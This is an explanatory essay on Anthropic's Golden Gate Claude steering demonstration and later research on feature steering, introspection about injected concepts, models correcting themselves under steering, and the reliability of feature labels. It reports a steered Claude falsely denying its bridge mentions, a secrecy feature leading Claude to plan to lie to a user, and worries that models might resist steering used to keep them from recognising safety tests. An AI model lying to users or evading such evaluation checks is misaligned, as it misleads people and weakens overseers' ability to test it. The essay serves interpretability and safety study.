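Nearly all the sentences in both records are fluent and grammatical. Willison's transcript contains one non-word, "divtain" where it should say "maintain", which may be a copying error. The model's tone stayed friendly while a user taunted it. Its replies correctly reflected that a game had started, that the rule covered ten responses, and that it was losing for a second time. The recipe has an ingredient list and numbered steps.

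Golden Gate Claude also gave some usable information, such as its name, its maker and a name for a pelican. But users could recognise the usable parts only if they already knew what a good answer would look like.

### A possible explanation

None of the people who posted these conversations could look inside the model as it wrote its replies, so what follows is inferred from how clamping works.

Clamping holds the bridge feature at the same high level at every token, which makes bridge-related words more likely throughout the reply. Whether one appears depends on how much the context restricts the next word. As an invented example, suppose that clamping multiplies the odds of a bridge word by 20. In the middle of a fixed phrase such as "2 cups all-purpose flour", the probability of a bridge word might rise from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 5,000. When the model has to name a pelican, it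 might rise from 2% to 29%. Steering could therefore leave grammar and set phrases intact while making names, ingredients and locations bridge-related.

The same arithmetic shows how an instruction could work and the model could still lose the game. Suppose that the rule against mentioning the bridge cuts those odds by a factor of ten. The probability at an open choice then falls from 29% to about 4%, which is a big improvement. But ten replies with five open choices each give the bridge 50 chances to appear, and the probability that it gets in at least once is about 86%. (This treats the choices as independent. In practice one mention probably makes the next more likely, since the model reads its own words back.)

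The tour-guide manner may have a similar origin. The bridge feature is normally strongly active in text about the bridge, which is often written by or for visitors. If the feature is constantly active, even while the model processes the question "where are you located?", the model could well respond as though the conversation were taking place at the bridge.

The denials are harder to explain. To answer a question about its earlier replies, the model has to use the tokens of those replies. The bridge feature would normally help the later layers find the mentions, but a clamped feature carries no information about the text. This might make a false denial more likely, but it can't fully explain the denials, because the words "Golden Gate Bridge" are still in the conversation and the layers before the midpoint process them as usual. Ordinary chatbots also sometimes give false accounts of what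 they wrote earlier, so Claude 3 Sonnet might have made some of these mistakes without steering.

The model's relapses after each apology are to be expected, because Anthropic had set the clamp from outside the conversation. The model's apologies and promises to do better are text, which can influence the words that come next but can't lower the clamp.

### Amusement and unease

Most of the surviving reactions are delighted. Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird" and, when it disappeared, wrote that he would miss it. Kevin Roose, who had covered the research for *The New York Times*, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz collected, "We can stop making LLMs now, this is the best one." One reader replied to the collection with a parody of the opening of Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", in which the universe is an endless bridge instead of a library.

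Some users liked the fixation. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wrote that future AI systems ought to have strange obsessions and never try to be human, while still being extremely competent. Jonathan Mannhart found it motivating to talk to something so excited about its subject, and thought it would be an incredible way to learn if he could choose the topic. He added that the model was not useful as it stood, and that this was intentional. Both he and Jskf wanted a slider to set the strength of the feature, a control Anthropic had left out of the public version. With a slider, users could have looked for a level at which the bridge influenced the answers without ruining them. The public could try only one setting, so it is unknown whether such a level existed for this feature. Researchers have since measured how much steering reduces the quality of open models' output.

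People who knew the field were less surprised. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that much of the hype came from people who had never come across steering before. He praised the size of the model and the abstractness of some of the features, but considered the advance incremental. The researcher Stephen Casper had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May, including a 95% chance that it would show hand-picked features being turned up or down. Afterwards he complained of "cherry-picked examples" and said the paper had failed to show that the method beat existing tools.

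Mowshowitz thought Casper's standard was unreasonable for a paper testing whether the technique worked at all, although he also wondered how typical its examples were. In the public version, Anthropic chose the feature but users chose the questions, and the bridge still came up in answers involving pelicans and pretzels.

There is much less evidence of unease. Mowshowitz wrote that some people found it "a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots like this", but he didn't name or quote any of them. The reaction is understandable given riceissa's transcript, in which the model repeatedly promises to stop, fails and apologises. That doesn't mean anything in the model was struggling, since the user's game invited this kind of text.

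Anthropic's own researchers had reported being similarly unnerved when they turned up a feature associated with slurs. Mowshowitz recounts that Claude alternated between using slurs and saying how horrible it was that it was using them. This is fairly similar to the bridge game, since in both cases the model produced the behaviour that the feature promoted and then disapproved of it in the same conversation.

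One participant in *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, a thread in the public chat of the software tool Pants, was alarmed by a statement from Anthropic rather than by the model's behavior. The participant quoted the company as saying the work made it more confident that "we're beginning to understand how large language models really work", and called this "a terrifying sentence to read", presumably because the company was already selling the models.

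## Can a steered model notice and correct the steering?

Golden Gate Claude owned up to mentioning the bridge when riceissa told it that it had, but it denied any obsession and kept bringing the bridge up. It's tempting to ask whether the model could tell that something was wrong with it. The question combines three abilities, which researchers have since tested separately:

- **Noticing odd words in its own output.** The words are in the conversation, so the model only has to read them.
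- **Detecting the altered activations themselves**, before they have affected anything the model has written.
- **Correcting course**, or returning to the user's question while the steering continues.

("Noticing" and "detecting" mean here only that the model's answers change depending on whether the oddity is present.)

### Asking a model about an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models can detect changes to their activations. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 under the title *Signs of introspection in large language models*. In his method, concept injection, Lindsey adds a steering vector for a known concept to the model's residual stream and then asks the model about its internal state. Because he knows which concept he added, he can check the answer.

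Lindsey made the vectors, one for each of 50 random words, without a sparse autoencoder. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words. In the test, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept, then named it, and stayed coherent.

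The rule about order excludes cases where the model could have inferred the answer from its own output. Lindsey notes that a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognise the obsession after a few sentences, but he doesn't count this as introspection. His example would fit Golden Gate Claude.

In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 did about as well, and both models outperformed Claude 3 Sonnet.

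Success peaked in a narrow range of settings, about two thirds of the way through the model and at strengths of 2 and 4. (These numbers multiply Lindsey's vectors, so they aren't comparable to multiples of a feature's maximum.) With weaker injections, the model usually reported nothing. With stronger ones, the concept dominated its response. For example, after an injection of "vegetables" it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Claude's claim to be the bridge looks like the same kind of failure.

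Sometimes the model denied an injection in words that the injection had clearly influenced: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a later layer, the model began to deny it, wrote "my typical amphitheaters", and then interrupted itself to report the injection. It may have noticed the injection only by reading the word it had just written.

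Lindsey tested whether the successes could be explained by injections making a model say yes to everything. Injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, to which the model would normally answer no, did not increase yes answers.

Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

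### Mixed results on open models

An independent researcher tried and failed to repeat the result on Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model from Meta. The researcher injected two of Lindsey's concepts, love and text in capitals, at five strengths, with 80 trials at each strength. None of the 400 replies met all four conditions, whereas a success rate like that of Opus 4.1 would have produced about 16 successes at the right strength. There were no false alarms in 80 control trials. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, and strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of gibberish.

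The researcher tested only two concepts, and using a compressed copy of the model may have affected the result. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something in Anthropic's post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Other groups have had more success by scoring detection and naming separately. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

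Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detecting an injected thought and naming it rely on largely separate parts of Google's Gemma 3 27B. One group of features normally pushes the model to answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts. An injection activates other features that suppress the first group, allowing the model to answer "yes".

At one strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues then removed a direction in its activations that drives refusals, on the theory that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, so models may deny injections partly because of their training. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injection in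 its written answers, but its activations contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms.

Measures like this, which use the model's leaning toward an answer as well as the answer it writes, can mislead. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), yes-or-no detection reached 97.3% accuracy at one setting, but only because the injection had pushed the model toward "yes" on every question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in the small Llama 3.1 8B, which injections also made more inclined to agree that humans can breathe underwater. The paper cautions that larger models may not have this problem, and Lindsey found no sign of it in his control for Opus 4.1.

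In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to identify the position instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not work out the position by reading its own output. Three small open models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing. They were less reliable when nothing was injected. The Llama model correctly answered "none" in 13% to 97% of those trials, depending on how the researchers labelled the positions. The team had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the success rates would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts.

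### Detecting steering or detecting oddness?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct "yes" in Lindsey's test doesn't prove that the model detected interference with its activations in particular. The model is in an unusual state in every trial with an injection, so it could answer correctly by reacting to anything unusual.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials where they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, much like the system-prompt version of Golden Gate Claude. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had done well at telling injections from ordinary trials, but they often classified these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

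Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer. Much of this dispute is about how strictly to define "introspection". Under either definition, someone who wants to steer a model without it reacting has a problem.

The ability also seems to depend on what researchers inject. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested an injected state representing pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, and a model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, none of the tests produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

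### Models that interrupt themselves

In all of these experiments, researchers ask a model about its state. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether a model corrects itself without being asked. They gave five open models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and boosted an unrelated SAE feature at every token of the reply. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. They used a judge model to score the answers and detect explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right".

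Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. In about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all its steered replies, the last attempt was better than the first. For the four smaller models, that figure stayed below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering.

In one case, the researchers asked the Llama model how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again. Its first attempt scored 0 and its second scored 75, although the second included an irrelevant law from optics.

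The obvious question is whether the model detected the steering or just read its own strange answer. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered replies, gave them to an unsteered copy of the model as if it had written them, and let it continue:

| | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off, off-topic opening supplied | 7.0% to 13.5% | about 95% |
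| Steering on, same questions | 2% to 3% | about 50% |

(The steered rate is lower than 7.4% because the openings had to be long, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.)

The visible text is enough to trigger a restart, so restarts don't require the model to detect the steering internally, though this doesn't rule out some internal detection. Steering also makes restarts rarer and less successful.

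It's harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, since the steering continues. The researchers compared how relevant the steered model's text was after different openings. The text scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the steered model's own corrections. On-topic text accounts for only about half the improvement. The correction itself may be unusually helpful context, or it may engage some internal process that counteracts the steering.

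Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features that they had linked to whether an answer matches its question, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't have this effect. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

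Instructions had a larger effect. A prompt telling the Llama model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but only 14.8% of replies both restarted and improved.

### What this means for the 2024 conversations

Golden Gate Claude apologized after the user complained, so its apologies are not evidence of introspection. Its unprompted remark about avoiding the bridge "this time" is not evidence either, because the model had already named the bridge in its opening greeting. Any later comment on its fixation could have come from reading the conversation.

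In another experiment relevant to these denials, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread at tokens before the forced word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for it. The effect was strongest when he injected the concept at a layer slightly over halfway through the model.

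The clamp on the bridge feature at the middle layer likewise covered the tokens before each mention of the bridge. This may have made the mentions look intended to the model, which could help explain why it saw no obsession. This is a guess, because nobody has published such a test on Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature clamped.

The failure to stop is less puzzling, since even Llama 3.3 70B usually didn't recover when told to watch for digressions. It did best in a narrow range of steering strengths just below the researchers' usual setting. One commenter on the essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that Golden Gate Claude often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded. The commenter offers no transcript, but riceissa's conversation contains one reply that doesn't name the bridge or the city.

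### Will steering keep working?

The essay argues that steering with a single vector may soon fail on more capable models. Steering has to be strong enough to keep the model from recovering but weak enough to leave it coherent. If better models recover more easily, the range between those limits could shrink to nothing. The author is particularly worried about safety tests in which researchers use steering to keep a model from recognising that it is being tested.

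The author had Claude run a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Claude tried to steer them into calling the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl, and used five simple programming questions to check whether the steering damaged other abilities. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while still able to program, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the usable range of steering strengths was also narrower for the larger of the three.

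McKenzie and colleagues cite some support for this from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that a common form of steering was less effective in larger Llama 2 models. But McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size in their own results from the effects of differences in design and training.

Commenters on the essay objected that it had tested only the crudest form of steering. One reported that a different method showed no clear decline in effectiveness with model size on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author conceded that making a model state a specific falsehood may be unusually hard, since larger models may store facts more redundantly. If so, the caracara result would be a poor guide to how well steering can change a model's tone or favourite topic.

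Lindsey's results also give reason to doubt that steering will soon stop working. Opus 4.1 was far more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, yet it reported correctly in only about a fifth of trials at the best settings, and strong injections still overwhelmed it. Companies still steer their large models in evaluations. The essay's author accepts that steering methods might improve as fast as models do, but points out that safety work relying on steering would then depend on researchers continuing to find better methods.

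## What did the demonstration show about the inside of the model?

Anthropic made a "precise, surgical" change to the bridge feature, and Claude's behaviour changed to match. Anthropic took this as a sign that it was beginning to understand language models. That conclusion is justified only to the extent that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" accurately describes what the feature does.

Templeton and colleagues set out to show that, for each of four showcase features, including the bridge, the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. The bridge feature did well on both counts. This is real evidence for a narrower claim than "we understand the model", and a couple of the paper's less famous features arguably support that narrower claim better than the bridge does.

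### Does the feature track the bridge?

The team took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus score how well the label fitted the text. A score of 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 meant it was vaguely related or related to words elsewhere in the passage, 2 meant it loosely fitted the highlighted words, and 3 meant it described those words cleanly.

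The bridge feature's strong activations all fitted its label well. The fit got worse as activations weakened, and at low levels the feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

A model from the same family did the grading, which isn't ideal, though the researchers checked some examples by hand. The choice of features is a bigger limitation. The team picked these four because they were easy to interpret, which made the automatic scoring more reliable. The researchers warn that the four don't represent the whole dictionary.

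Nobody knows why the weak activations are less specific. A weak activation may represent low confidence that the bridge is the topic, or the feature may represent something slightly broader than its label. The SAE may also have separated the concepts imperfectly. If the direction represents "the bridge and, to a lesser degree, its surroundings", then steering by clamping it far above its maximum could bring in the surroundings too. Golden Gate Claude's weather reports and cargo ships would fit this explanation, but ordinary text about the bridge also mentions fog and ships.

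The scores also measure only specificity, which is whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. A feature that tracks the bridge should be sensitive too, meaning that it is active when the bridge is present. A feature that responded only to the full English name would score perfectly on specificity but miss every reference to "that big orange bridge in San Francisco".

Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity because it's hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also ranked first for a picture of the bridge, after they excluded features that were also active on a picture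 of Taylor Swift.

A feature that only matched English words could not have passed those checks. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as direct a reference to the bridge as possible, so the checks don't measure how often the feature misses indirect references.

There is also a question about whether the model has *a* bridge feature at all. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next four most active features stood for:

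- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The features closest in direction to the bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Larger SAEs can also divide a concept more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

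Several overlapping directions in the model help to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge feature is the most specific entry for it that one dictionary happens to contain. The experiments didn't establish that the model has a separate bridge part with clear edges, so the word "surgical" is misleading if it suggests one.

### Why steering is a test of the label

A label based on activations can correctly describe when a feature is active but still be wrong about what the feature does. If later layers used the bridge feature only to predict that a text comes from a travel website, or didn't use it at all, the feature would still be active on the same texts, and people would still label it "Golden Gate Bridge".

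Researchers can tell these cases apart by steering, especially in contexts where the feature is normally inactive. A request for a love story doesn't mention the bridge, so if the bridge appears in the story only after researchers clamp the feature, the clamp must have caused it. In a conversation already about San Francisco, a mention of the bridge would prove very little. Templeton and colleagues note that they chose the labels by looking only at contexts where the features were active, then intervened where the features were inactive. Each success therefore confirmed a prediction about contexts that hadn't been used to choose the label.

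A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the result would otherwise be surprising. The transit infrastructure feature is a fairly weak case, because it responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. When asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally suggested walking. With the feature set to five times its maximum, it suggested walking across the bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's feature research, quotes this exchange. The feature's label would have fit an answer about a train, a ferry or a tunnel equally well, so it didn't predict much.

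The bridge result is more specific, but it could also have a shallow explanation. The direction may only make bridge-related words more likely, without engaging anything that could be called the model's concept of the bridge. Claude's claim to *be* the bridge is some evidence against this, since the model used the bridge to answer a question about itself. But a large enough increase in the probability of those words might produce the same sentence.

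The feature for errors in code is harder to explain away, partly because the researchers narrowed down what it represents before they steered with it. It was active when programs in three programming languages misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling appeared in ordinary English directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs, which contain no typo.

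When the team turned the feature up, Claude invented an error message for a correct program, and when they turned it down, Claude gave the right answer for the misspelled one. When they also added a prompt for another line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though they caution that this last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. But turning down a direction that merely favoured words like "error" could not easily have produced the right answer for the misspelled program.

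The addition feature may be the best evidence. It responds to functions that add numbers, and to functions that call them, but not to equivalent functions that multiply. When the researchers amplified it, Claude gave 3 as the result of multiplying 1 by 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both that wrong answer and a matching explanation.

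It's a pity, in a way, that the public demonstration used the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A chatbot that mistakes multiplication for addition would be much less fun to talk to, but people could learn more from it about what a feature does inside the model.

### What the steering results don't establish

Clamping the feature shows how the model's later layers react to a signal far stronger than any they receive from ordinary text. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature this way, or how much the later layers rely on it at its usual level. Researchers can measure that reliance through ablation, which means setting an active feature to zero and measuring how the prediction changes.

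Templeton and colleagues did this for some other features. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A person might use the same concepts to work out the answer. But only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th.

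So a feature can be very active without contributing much to the answer, or contribute a lot without being very active. High activation on text about the bridge doesn't prove that the bridge feature contributes much to the model's output there. The researchers also call the basketball example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the features they found mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps in between.

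The demonstration did not show that most features behave as well as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind it, reports a test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. That makes them a better unit of study than neurons, but neurons are so hard to interpret that a feature can be clearer than a neuron and still be unclear.

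The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They think they are probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude. They also have no correct answer to check a dictionary against, and they describe superposition, the theory behind the method, as useful but not well tested.

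**That a safety-related label gives safe control.** The paper is blunter about this than the announcement was. It says that the work does not show any features to be "actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. Many of its safety examples involve making the model worse. At five times its maximum, a feature for unsafe code led Claude to write a program that reserved one byte too little memory and never released it. A secrecy feature at the same strength led Claude to plan to lie to a user. It doesn't follow that turning these features down would make the code secure or the model honest, since the model may have other ways of producing the same behaviour. (The paper does have a few encouraging cases, such as a feature for openness and honesty that got Claude to admit it couldn't forget a word.)

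A feature's label can also easily mislead someone who wants to use it. The researchers describe one of the safety features as "gender bias awareness" because it responds to text about gender disparities in professions. When they asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse, the ordinary model alternated between "she" and "he". With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude used only female pronouns and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. This fits the texts that activate the feature, but it's close to the opposite of the less biased answers a developer might reasonably expect from the label.

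### Do labels predict effects?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues raised the possible problem that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but wrote that they had not seen evidence of this. Three studies from 2026, all using open models, are relevant to this question.

#### Steering as a check on labels

Ronge and colleagues point out that steering in Anthropic's research is meant to be a way of controlling models and is also the main check on the labels given to features. Another language model writes most of these labels, without any information about what the feature does to the output. If steering is unreliable, this check on the labels is unreliable too.

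They repeated the main steps with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but the steering results were sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes, and found features that activated in odd places. They conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often isn't reliable enough for safety-critical use, and they want researchers to focus more on predicting and controlling what models output.

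Steering results depend on the settings used, which is a problem for the argument that steering a model shows we understand it. If someone tries several strengths and layers and reports the one that worked, the success is weaker evidence for the feature's label than it looks. If nothing works, they can still say that they haven't found the right setting.

Ronge and colleagues studied Llama rather than Claude, and they openly assume that different models trained under similar conditions develop similar features. Anthropic's researchers have relied on the same assumption, but a different model with different SAEs could have messier features. Sensitivity to context also can't have been much of an obstacle to steering with the bridge feature, since the bridge came up so often in answers to users' own questions. That isn't evidence about the other features in the dictionary, though.

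#### One label at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, object to testing a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one typical strength. They varied the strength, steered several features together, and compared the results with those from steering in random directions. Their models were Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, all much smaller than today's leading systems.

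One Qwen feature seemed to stand for the disclaimers that chatbots give about being an AI without feelings. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 replies at each strength:

| Strength of the added vector | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

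(For scale, the model's own activations had an average length of about 1,577 on the researchers' test prompts.)

Turning the feature down reduced the disclaimers, as expected from its label. Turning it up made them disappear, although the label suggested there would be more, or at least no fewer. At +500 the model often wrote like a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

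Most of the philosophizing at +500 was partly broken text. Only 12 of the 96 replies had reasonably varied wording and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for signs such as very short replies and the same word many times in a row, flagged none of the broken replies, so a researcher relying on it would have taken them all for fluent text.

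Gemma gave a cleaner result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down a feature for disclaimers and comparisons with humans, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share in which the model called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as normal. A reader of the feature's label would expect fewer disclaimers but not the switch to "we", so the label leaves out part of what the feature does.

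The researchers then turned down three Qwen features at once: the disclaimer feature and two others labelled as philosophy of mind and as wonder about the cosmos. Nothing in these labels suggests a connection to cooking. Turning down any one of them at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but turning down all three together produced meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 replies. One soup recipe, for example, called for "Tomato Vc. 100+".

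The size of the push doesn't explain this. Random pushes that distorted the activations by the same amount produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 replies. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 replies, though they damaged the text in other ways. Some of the results carried over to the other models, but in one of the Llama tests, a single feature did about as much damage as three when the pushes were the same size.

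Anthropic could answer that it never claimed a label would hold at every strength, and that the tests may have started from poor labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen based their labels on a limited set of the models' own replies instead of a large collection of texts, and they acknowledge that a broader search might have revealed the contemplative side of the disclaimer feature. They also can't say how common such surprises are. They screened 50 Qwen features using 12,000 replies and found no further convincing case. They attribute this to Qwen's text becoming incoherent at about the strength where its style begins to change.

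The study also produced an effect similar to Golden Gate Claude, on a smaller scale. Turning up Llama's top-ranked feature, which related to science and the capabilities of AI, made its vocabulary appear in 50% to 80% of replies about soup, engines and tyres, while 83.3% of the replies stayed intact. The kind of steering used on the bridge feature clearly works on some features. But the study gives reason to doubt that one success at one strength shows that the label describes what the feature does.

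#### Concepts and functions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ask whether a feature has the same effect every time it is active. They used Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed the feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature had one consistent effect, removing it would raise and lower the scores of the same tokens in the same proportions every time.

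They distinguish two roles a feature can have. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features help with an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier pattern and copying the word that came after it. Adding up their results for the three SAEs gives the following:

| Effect of removing the feature | Value-like | Pointer-like |
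|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A small number of directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Two opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern the method could identify | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total with enough data | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about one in 400 value-like features had a single consistent effect. The pointer-like features were mostly diffuse or unclassifiable, which makes sense because a feature that helps with copying should favour whichever word is being copied, such as "apple" or "car".

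These inconsistent features still affect the model's answers. When the model had to sort words by rules given in the prompt, removing nine pointer-like features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. So a feature can have an understandable role and a large effect on the answer without providing a fixed direction for steering.

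The best defense of the bridge feature is that Hoang and colleagues set a standard that Golden Gate Claude would fail as well. The clamp made the model write about tolls in one reply and bricks in another, but readers could see that both replies were about the bridge. A feature may have a consistent topic while its effect on individual tokens varies, and the study didn't measure topics. The study also removed features that were active at normal levels, whereas Anthropic pushed one far beyond its normal range, and a very strong push may well have a more uniform effect than a small removal. All the data come from one layer of one small model. More than half of the features in the table have no identifiable pattern, but the researchers warn against reading this as a finding about those features.

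That defence works for steering the model towards the bridge, but less well for the claim about understanding. Understanding a model requires knowing what its features do at their normal strength, and Hoang and colleagues have studied thousands of features under those conditions, which the public demonstration never tested. Someone with access to Claude 3 Sonnet could run the matching experiment for the bridge by removing the feature while the model reads many ordinary texts about the bridge, then checking what the model gets wrong.

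## Can others reproduce it, and do simpler methods work as well?

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) is the closest public attempt to repeat the demonstration. It used a different SAE to steer an open model toward the Eiffel Tower. The steering worked up to a point, but a short written instruction to the same model worked much better.

### An Eiffel Tower version of Llama

Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers. Other researchers had trained SAEs for some of those layers and published them on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse the features of open models and steer with them. His search found Eiffel Tower features in every layer that had an SAE. He wanted a middle layer, like Anthropic's, and in layer 15 only one feature clearly represented the tower. Neuronpedia lists it as feature 21,576 of 131,072, with a label written by one of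 Google's Gemini models. The texts that activated it most strongly all mentioned the tower, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

He started by adding the feature's direction at various strengths and reading the replies. The right strength depended on the question. When he asked the model who it was, a vector of length 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and one of length 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, length 8 had no obvious effect, and the model clearly mentioned the tower only at length 11.

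Anthropic's settings of 5 to 10 times the maximum would correspond to vectors of about 25 to 50 here. Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and he couldn't explain why Anthropic could go so high. Part of the answer may be the unit. A typical activation at layer 15 of this model has a length of about 15, which gives the following comparison:

| Multiple of the feature's maximum | Length of the added vector | Compared with the activation's own length |
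|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.8 (Louapre's best setting) | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 48 | 3.2 |

At ten times its maximum activation, the tower feature would be three times as large as everything else in the residual stream. The same multiple could work in Sonnet if the bridge feature's maximum was much smaller relative to Sonnet's activations.

To find the best strength, Louapre borrowed a scoring method from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods. A second language model reads each reply and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether the concept is present (*c*), whether the reply does what the user asked (*i*), and whether it is fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

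$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

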